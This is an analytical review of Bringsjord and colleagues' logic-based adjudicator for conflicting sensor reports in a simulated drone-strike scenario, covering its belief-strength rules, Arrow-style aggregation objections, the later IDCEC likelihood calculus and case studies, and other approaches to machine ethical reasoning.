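If the high-altitude drone had never reported, the radar, which mistakes an engine for a weapon, would be the only agent with a belief about ρ2 at t₃. The adjudicator would then have some support for ρ2 and none for its negation. In the published version, the drone's useless report happens to offset the radar's mistake, which benefits the two men inside.

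The two reasons for denying ρ2 also have different practical consequences. If the building is empty, a strike is pointless, and the squad should look for the attackers elsewhere. If it contains civilians, a strike would kill them, and the squad may need to protect them. In the paper's table, the utilities are 0 and −γ, respectively. Once the adjudicator has reduced both reports to "ρ2 is false", it can't distinguish the two situations.

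All this casts doubt on the claim that the method adjudicates arguments by their internal structure. Bringsjord and colleagues say that their adjudicator may disregard one agent's assertion when another agent offers a competing assertion with a more likely argument, and that the hospital scenario is this sort of situation. But the calculation of the strengths doesn't use any argument's likelihood, and the adjudicator doesn't disregard any agent's conclusion because of a flaw in the agent's reasoning.

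The scenario contains enough information to reach the same verdict on better grounds than a majority. The high-altitude drone's argument has a premise like "if anyone were inside, my scan would have detected them". An adjudicator that examined this premise could compare it with the two later detections and reject the high-altitude report. It would then have to choose between the radar and the repaired drone. Both observed the men and the object they were working on, but the repaired drone saw the object through a window and identified it as an engine, which also explains why the radar took it for a weapon. This is a good reason to believe the repaired drone.

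Duplicate sensors could reverse the result, because the head count ignores shared sources of error. Suppose the squad had used three identical radars from the same position, and all three made the same mistake about the engine. Three agents would affirm ρ2 and two would deny it, so ρ2 would reach level 3, its negation would not, and the strike would pass the one clause in dispute.

### The drone that contradicts itself

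The faulty drone's report raises a different problem, because it isn't clear how the adjudicator gets from a contradiction to withholding. In classical logic a contradiction proves everything, including ρ2. Suppose a person is both inside and not inside. Since the person is inside, "the person is inside or ρ2 holds" is true. But the person is not inside, so ρ2 must hold. The same steps prove the opposite if "ρ2 is false" replaces "ρ2 holds".

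By the belief rule of μC, the faulty drone should therefore believe both ρ2 and its negation, whereas withholding means believing neither. If the rule were applied literally, the drone would count as both affirming and denying ρ2. At t₂, two agents would then deny ρ2, one would affirm it and none would withhold, so a head count would give a strength of 3 instead of the published 2.

The timing might avoid this problem, since the belief rule in μC produces beliefs only at times later than the beliefs it starts from. On that reading, the drone could hold the contradiction at t₁ without yet having drawn any conclusions from it. But the authors don't apply the restriction to the other sensors. The high-altitude drone believes at t₀ both that the building is empty and that ρ2 is false.

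If the faulty drone also draws its conclusions immediately, the adjudicator's beliefs become contradictory too. The adjudicator knows what the drone believes, so it can work out that the drone believes ρ2. But the adjudicator also believes that the drone withholds, and therefore that the drone does not believe ρ2. The adjudicator can prove anything from this contradiction, including that the strike is permissible.

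Some other principle has to produce the withholding. *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* describes one candidate, which most theories of defeasible reasoning assume: an argument for a statement and an argument for its negation defeat each other, so the reasoner should withhold belief about the statement. Under this principle, the faulty drone would withhold belief about whether the person is inside, and it has no other evidence about ρ2. But μC has no such rule. Even if the richer calculus in the paper's appendix stops the drone from proving everything, the adjudicator would still need a reason to conclude that the drone lacks a belief about ρ2.

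It might be more sensible to ignore a broken sensor. A drone that withholds judgment because of a software bug gives little information about the building, unlike one that has looked carefully and found the evidence balanced. The method treats the two alike, so the malfunction lowers the strength from 3 to 2 at t₂. If the adjudicator ignored the faulty reading, the strength would stay at 3 until the radar reported.

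But discarding the whole reading would lose evidence. The bug occurred because somebody was walking through a doorway, which was the first sign that the high-altitude drone's report might be wrong or out of date. The adjudicator doesn't use this evidence.

### What the authors implemented

Bringsjord and colleagues simulated the scenario in ShadowProver. They gave the prover four inputs, one for the adjudicator's reasoning about each report, and recorded how long it took to process each input.

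| Report | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- |
| High-altitude drone | 3.52 |
| Low-altitude drone, faulty | 3.82 |
| Radar | 2.88 |
| Low-altitude drone, repaired | 2.87 |

Reasoning about what the other agents believe takes about 13 seconds in total, which would be quick enough for many decisions by a human commander. The paper gives no separate time for calculating the strengths or for checking the strike against all five clauses of the doctrine. It also includes no test of how the time grows with more sensors or longer arguments, which would matter in practice because the reports here are very simple.

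They acknowledge that the implementation is incomplete. They call only the first of the lab's Four Steps complete, since they have chosen an ethical principle. They describe the second, automating the reasoning, as partly complete because ShadowProver handles only part of it. The third, building the reasoning into a robot's operating system, is incomplete, though they say that finishing it would require no new research. They call the fourth, putting that operating system into a physical robot, partly complete and say that the gaps in the third step prevent them from finishing it. It is unclear what part of the fourth step they had finished for this case, since they describe a simulation in a theorem prover and no physical robot. They also admit taking liberties in assuming that the sensors could perceive what the scenario requires.

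## Objections, replies and successor systems, 2021 to 2026

An adjudicator turns the views of several agents into one verdict. Mathematicians and economists have proved theorems about which ways of doing this can work. Bringsjord and colleagues first answer an objection people had raised with them, that their framework conflicts with the best known of these theorems, by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

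### Arrow's theorem and combined judgments

Arrow's theorem is about rules that take each voter's ranking of some options and return a ranking for the group. With at least three options and a finite number of voters (two or more), no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It returns a ranking whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
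- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the group always adopts.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved similar results for yes-or-no judgments about propositions, which are closer to sensor output. Roughly, if the propositions have close enough logical connections, one member must be a dictator under any rule that meets four conditions. The rule must accept any consistent judgments from the members, always return consistent and complete judgments for the group, respect unanimity, and settle each proposition only by the members' judgments on that proposition.

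Bringsjord and colleagues argue that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to their adjudicator because it is a "benevolent dictator", or better, a "philosopher king". This misidentifies the dictator, who in Arrow's theorem is one of the voters and submits a ranking like everyone else. The adjudicator in the hospital scenario submits no report. It serves as the rule, and every rule determines its own result, including an ordinary majority vote. If that were enough for dictatorship, every rule would be dictatorial and the theorem would be trivial. By Arrow's definition, a majority vote among three drones has no dictator, since any two can outvote the third.

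Their other reply is that the agents submit arguments, whereas Arrow's voters submit only preferences. This works against Arrow, because a report that a bomb is in a warehouse isn't a ranking. It could also work against Dietrich and List, whose conditions exclude any rule that takes into account what an agent thinks about other propositions, as a rule that weighs the agent's reasons would. But the 2021 strength levels leave out the arguments and count each report as a vote.

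The Dietrich–List result doesn't apply to the hospital scenario because only clause ρ2 is in dispute, and a majority vote on one proposition can't contradict itself. Majority votes can produce a contradiction when two clauses are in dispute, for example if three agents also disagree about ρ5, the clause that the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

| Agent | ρ2 holds | ρ5 holds | Both hold |
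| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority is two to one for each clause and two to one against their conjunction. Under the 2021 head count, ρ2, ρ5 and the denial that they both hold all reach level 3.

Bringsjord and colleagues don't discuss this case. They divide a principle into clauses, which suggests that the adjudicator should decide each clause separately and then combine the results. But it would then approve an action that two of its three agents consider impermissible. If it combined the agents' overall verdicts instead, it would lose the advantage of consulting each agent on the part that agent knows about. It could also accept a clause only when every agent does, which would keep the verdicts consistent but let one faulty sensor block any action. Bringsjord and colleagues evidently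 considered the problem unsolved, since they thank the Office of Naval Research for supporting their "current efforts to surmount" Arrow's theorem and its descendants.

### Perception and hand-coded knowledge

Two further objections concern the adjudicator's inputs. One is that getting from a camera image to a formula for "these men are civilians" may be harder than any later step. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this, but say that perception is outside their expertise and that they expect other people's work on it to fit together with theirs.

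The other is that people have to write the adjudicator's background knowledge by hand. The authors plan to connect it to ontologies and knowledge graphs, which store facts in a form that software can reason with. In the hospital scenario, they suggest, such knowledge could have strengthened the low-altitude drone's argument that the men were planning an attack. (In the scenario itself, it was the radar that reached this conclusion.)

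They also suggest that automated reasoning could produce new knowledge by itself, which they call "learning ex nihilo". An agent would draw conclusions from what it perceives, then reason further from those conclusions as it perceives more. But to get from percepts to conclusions, it needs a premise like "people who secretly assemble weapons are planning an attack". Somebody has to supply that premise unless the agent can infer it by a nondeductive method, in which case it may be false.

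### From head counts to likelihoods

Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024), in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, addressed the problem of perception and graded beliefs differently. Their calculus, IDCEC, is an inductive version of the lab's deontic cognitive event calculus. ShadowAdjudicator, which builds on ShadowProver, searches for arguments in this calculus and compares their strengths. The appendix to the 2021 paper contains an earlier, similar calculus with levels from −6 to 6, and ShadowAdjudicator dates from 2020.

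IDCEC grades beliefs by "cognitive likelihood":

| Level | Name |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Certain |
| 4 | Evident |
| 3 | Overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt |
| 2 | Likely |
| 1 | More likely than not |
| 0 | Counterbalanced |

Levels −1 to −5 mirror the positive ones, so −2 means "unlikely". The levels are not probabilities. In probability theory, every theorem of logic has probability 1, but a theorem nobody has heard of doesn't get level 5, because nobody believes it. The treatment of negation isn't settled. According to a theorem in a note on the scale, if φ is at 5 then not-φ is at 0, but one of the same authors' case studies reverses the sign, which would put not-φ at −5.

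Four rules produce graded beliefs:

- **Hearing:** if someone tells an agent that φ, the agent later believes φ at level 1.
- **Perceiving:** if an agent perceives that φ, it believes φ at level 4.
- **Persistence:** an agent keeps a belief at its level unless the available information proves that it no longer holds that belief.
- **Weakest premise:** if an agent believes φ₁, …, φₘ at levels σ₁, …, σₘ, none of them negative, and these statements prove φ without proving a contradiction, then the agent believes φ at level min(σ₁, …, σₘ).

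Suppose an agent sees that the front exit is blocked and hears that the back exit is locked. It can conclude that both exits are unusable, but only at level 1. In the lab's 2017 system, an agent was certain of what it perceived. The lab now reserves certainty for mathematics, because what an agent sees may be an illusion.

These rules repair several faults in μC. The adjudicator can now infer a weak belief in φ from a radar report of φ, and it can drop an old belief when it has proof against that belief. The consistency condition in the weakest-premise rule also stops the adjudicator from proving anything from the faulty drone's contradictory belief in the hospital scenario.

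To apply the rule with this condition, however, a program has to establish that the premises do *not* prove a contradiction, and for first-order logic no program can confirm this in every case where it is true. Persistence has the same problem. Bringsjord and colleagues want inference rules whose applications a machine can check (their desideratum d5), and these two rules don't fully satisfy that. In practice, the lab stops its provers after a time limit, so a program that treats a failed search as proof of consistency could miss a contradiction that a longer search would have found.

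### Three case studies

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant, Jones, picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3 to reveal a donkey. Jones should switch to door 2, which wins two times in three, but most people think switching makes no difference. Bringsjord and colleagues put the argument for switching at level 4 because it rests on what the agent perceives of the game. The argument for staying assumes that the two closed doors are now equally likely to hide the prize. The only support they find for this assumption is that many people say it, so they put the argument at level 1, and the argument for switching defeats it.

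This result depends on treating the rules of the game as something Jones perceives. In the published example, however, the host *tells* Jones that one door hides the prize and that the host knows which one. The hearing rule gives Jones only a level 1 belief in each statement, and the weakest-premise rule then lowers the argument for switching to level 1 as well. The two arguments therefore tie, although only one is valid.

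Their second study gives a physical robot, PERI.2, a puzzle in which a player places nine colored shapes on a three-by-three grid by following picture clues. One clue limits the blue square to four locations. Once other pieces fill three of them, PERI.2 proves that the square belongs in the fourth and puts it there. When the researchers hide some of the clues with a fog machine, PERI.2 can't find a proof and doesn't act. The experiment is a useful test of missing information, but no source in it contradicts another.

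The third study reworks the hospital scenario. People inside a building are handling an unknown device, in an area with a history of terrorist training, and the adjudicator must judge whether they pose a threat. A high-altitude drone, a low-altitude drone with a camera and a ground vehicle with wall-penetrating radar inspect the building. Each of these agents runs on ARCADIA, a computer model of human attention and perception. On every cycle, ARCADIA's components propose items such as a moving object or a new command, and the system selects one to focus on. An agent that forms a complete representation of an object and attends to it sends the result to the adjudicator.

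The sensors' role is smaller than it was in 2021. They perceive and communicate but have no beliefs of their own about whether an attack would be ethical. The adjudicator alone interprets what they perceive, using a rule that the researchers wrote for this scenario. If h, r and l are the levels at which the high-altitude drone, the radar and the low-altitude drone support a statement, the adjudicator believes it at level

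max(h/4, r/4, l/2)

The low-altitude drone's camera therefore counts twice as much as either of the other sensors. A sensor that detects neither a threat nor the absence of one contributes 0.

The table compares the published levels with a recalculation that is not in the paper. The recalculation assumes that a sensor supporting "threat" at level 4 supports "no threat" at −4, and vice versa.

| Time | New observation | Published level for "threat" | Rule applied to "threat" | Rule applied to "no threat" |
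| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t₀ | High-altitude drone sees only the building | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t₁ | Dust blocks the low-altitude drone's view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t₂ | Radar detects two men around a suspicious device | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t₃ | Low-altitude drone sees that the device is a car engine | −2 | 1 | 2 |

At t₂, weighting reduces the radar's level of 4 to 1, as published. At t₃, the low-altitude drone supports "no threat" at 4, which weighting reduces to 2. Reversing the sign gives −2 for "threat", also as published. But applying the rule directly to "threat" gives 1, because the radar's weighted 1 is still the maximum. The printed rule therefore gives two incompatible levels for the same statement. A rule that took the weighted value furthest from zero would reproduce every published level.

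Multiplying the levels at all is also a problem. The authors insist that the levels are fixed grades of belief, not numbers in an interval, but multiplying would turn a radar belief at level 3 into 0.75, which isn't on the scale.

Even so, this version handles evidence better than the head count did. A scan that detects nothing now leaves the adjudicator undecided, whereas in 2021 it counted as evidence against the strike. Because the rule takes a maximum, three identical radars have no more influence than one, so duplicate errors can't outvote a good camera. But independent confirmation doesn't add weight either.

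The simulation only partly addresses the perception objection. It uses a virtual grid where special tiles represent the men, the device and the dust, so the sensors never have to recognize an engine in a real image. The researchers also chose the weights by hand. The adjudicator no longer addresses the ethical question, since it reports how likely a threat is without applying the Doctrine of Double Effect or any other principle.

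### Choosing actions and principles

The lab continued to address ethics in a study of US Airways Flight 1549, which lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The 2021 adjudicator judges an action that somebody has already proposed. In this study, an artificial agent starts with an obligation and beliefs that may contradict one another, and looks for the actions most likely to fulfill the obligation. The method combines cognitive likelihoods with automated planning, and the agent has to work out that the river is a possible landing site. Because the obligation is given at the start, the method doesn't determine which obligation should prevail when two conflict.

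In the joint position paper by the computer scientist Vivek Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit that they have no ready answer to a similar problem. As far as they can tell, each of the main ethical theories is inconsistent with each of the others. Nallur proposes that when principles conflict, a machine should follow the one that the people immediately affected prefer in that kind of situation. One of his examples is a robot that lets relatives and caregivers see and talk to an elderly patient by video. When the patient is in the bedroom, a caregiver's need for access may conflict with the patient's privacy.

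This approach respects differences between people and cases, but in the bedroom example the patient and the caregiver may prefer different principles, and the machine then has to combine their preferences. If there are three or more principles to rank, this is the problem Arrow's theorem describes. The theorem applies more directly here than to sensors reporting on a building.

In the same paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also argue that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics because applying an ethical principle requires facts about the present situation that no data about the past contain. The same reasoning would imply that machine learning cannot recognize cats, since a system trained to do so also has to classify photographs it has never seen. Their argument doesn't rule out a trained system that applies a principle correctly in new situations, and whether a given system does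 so has to be tested. Their coauthor Louise Dennis, also a computer scientist, allows that learned ethical reasoning may be good enough for some applications.

Dennis also shows how correct reasoning from badly encoded knowledge can give the wrong verdict. A smart home should turn on the lights for a nighttime evacuation, even though this uses electricity. But if its designers have encoded electricity use as an intended harm, the Doctrine of Double Effect forbids turning on the lights, and even a flawless theorem prover will reach that verdict. Proofs can't reveal this kind of error in hand-coded knowledge, so she recommends validating the knowledge separately, for example by checking every way a scenario could unfold.

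Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also disagree with Nallur and Dennis about whether artificial moral agents already exist. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues accepted that their agents lack emotions and subjective experience, but argued that logic can still capture the structure of both. By 2023, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu were presenting the existence of artificial moral agents as a theorem. It relies on a definition that counts any artificial agent capable of the Four Steps as a moral agent. Nallur and Dennis agree that the theorem follows, but doubt that the definitions capture what people usually mean.

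### Two approaches from outside the lab

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, treat ethical principles as assumptions that arguments can attack. They weight the facts of a case and use these weights to calculate the strength of each attack. In their example, a patient refuses medication offered by a care robot. The risk of physical harm has weight 7 and the refusal has weight 9. If the user tolerates no inconsistency, the program returns two solutions, which are to act for the patient's benefit and give the medication, or to respect the patient's autonomy and not give it. If the user tolerates inconsistency up to 7, the program also returns a solution that keeps both principles and supports both actions, with weight 7 for giving the medication and 9 for not giving it. Baldi and colleagues read this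 as a slight recommendation not to give it, which a human can override. They deliberately avoid weighting the principles, but comparing 7 with 9 implicitly does some of that, because it treats a point of medical risk as equal to a point of reluctance.

Language models can also adjudicate. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) have several models debate a question from different philosophical positions, while another model scores each challenge and rebuttal from 0 to 1 on logic and on ethics. The two scores are combined with weights that sum to 1, and one side wins the exchange if its lead reaches a set threshold. Unlike the 2021 strength levels, these scores depend on the content of the arguments, but they come from a model's judgment, not from inference rules that a program could check. The choice of weights can reverse the outcome.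 Giovannelli and Kent had an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debate whether free will exists, ten times under each of three weight settings. The Empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic or gave weight to both, and the Supernaturalist did better when it scored only ethics, although the arguments were similar. That would be a serious flaw in a judge of conflicting sensor reports, because the ethical merits of a report have no bearing on where a bomb is. Setting the ethics weight to zero would remove the explicit ethics score, but as Giovannelli and Kent point out, it would not remove the values that a language model absorbs in training.
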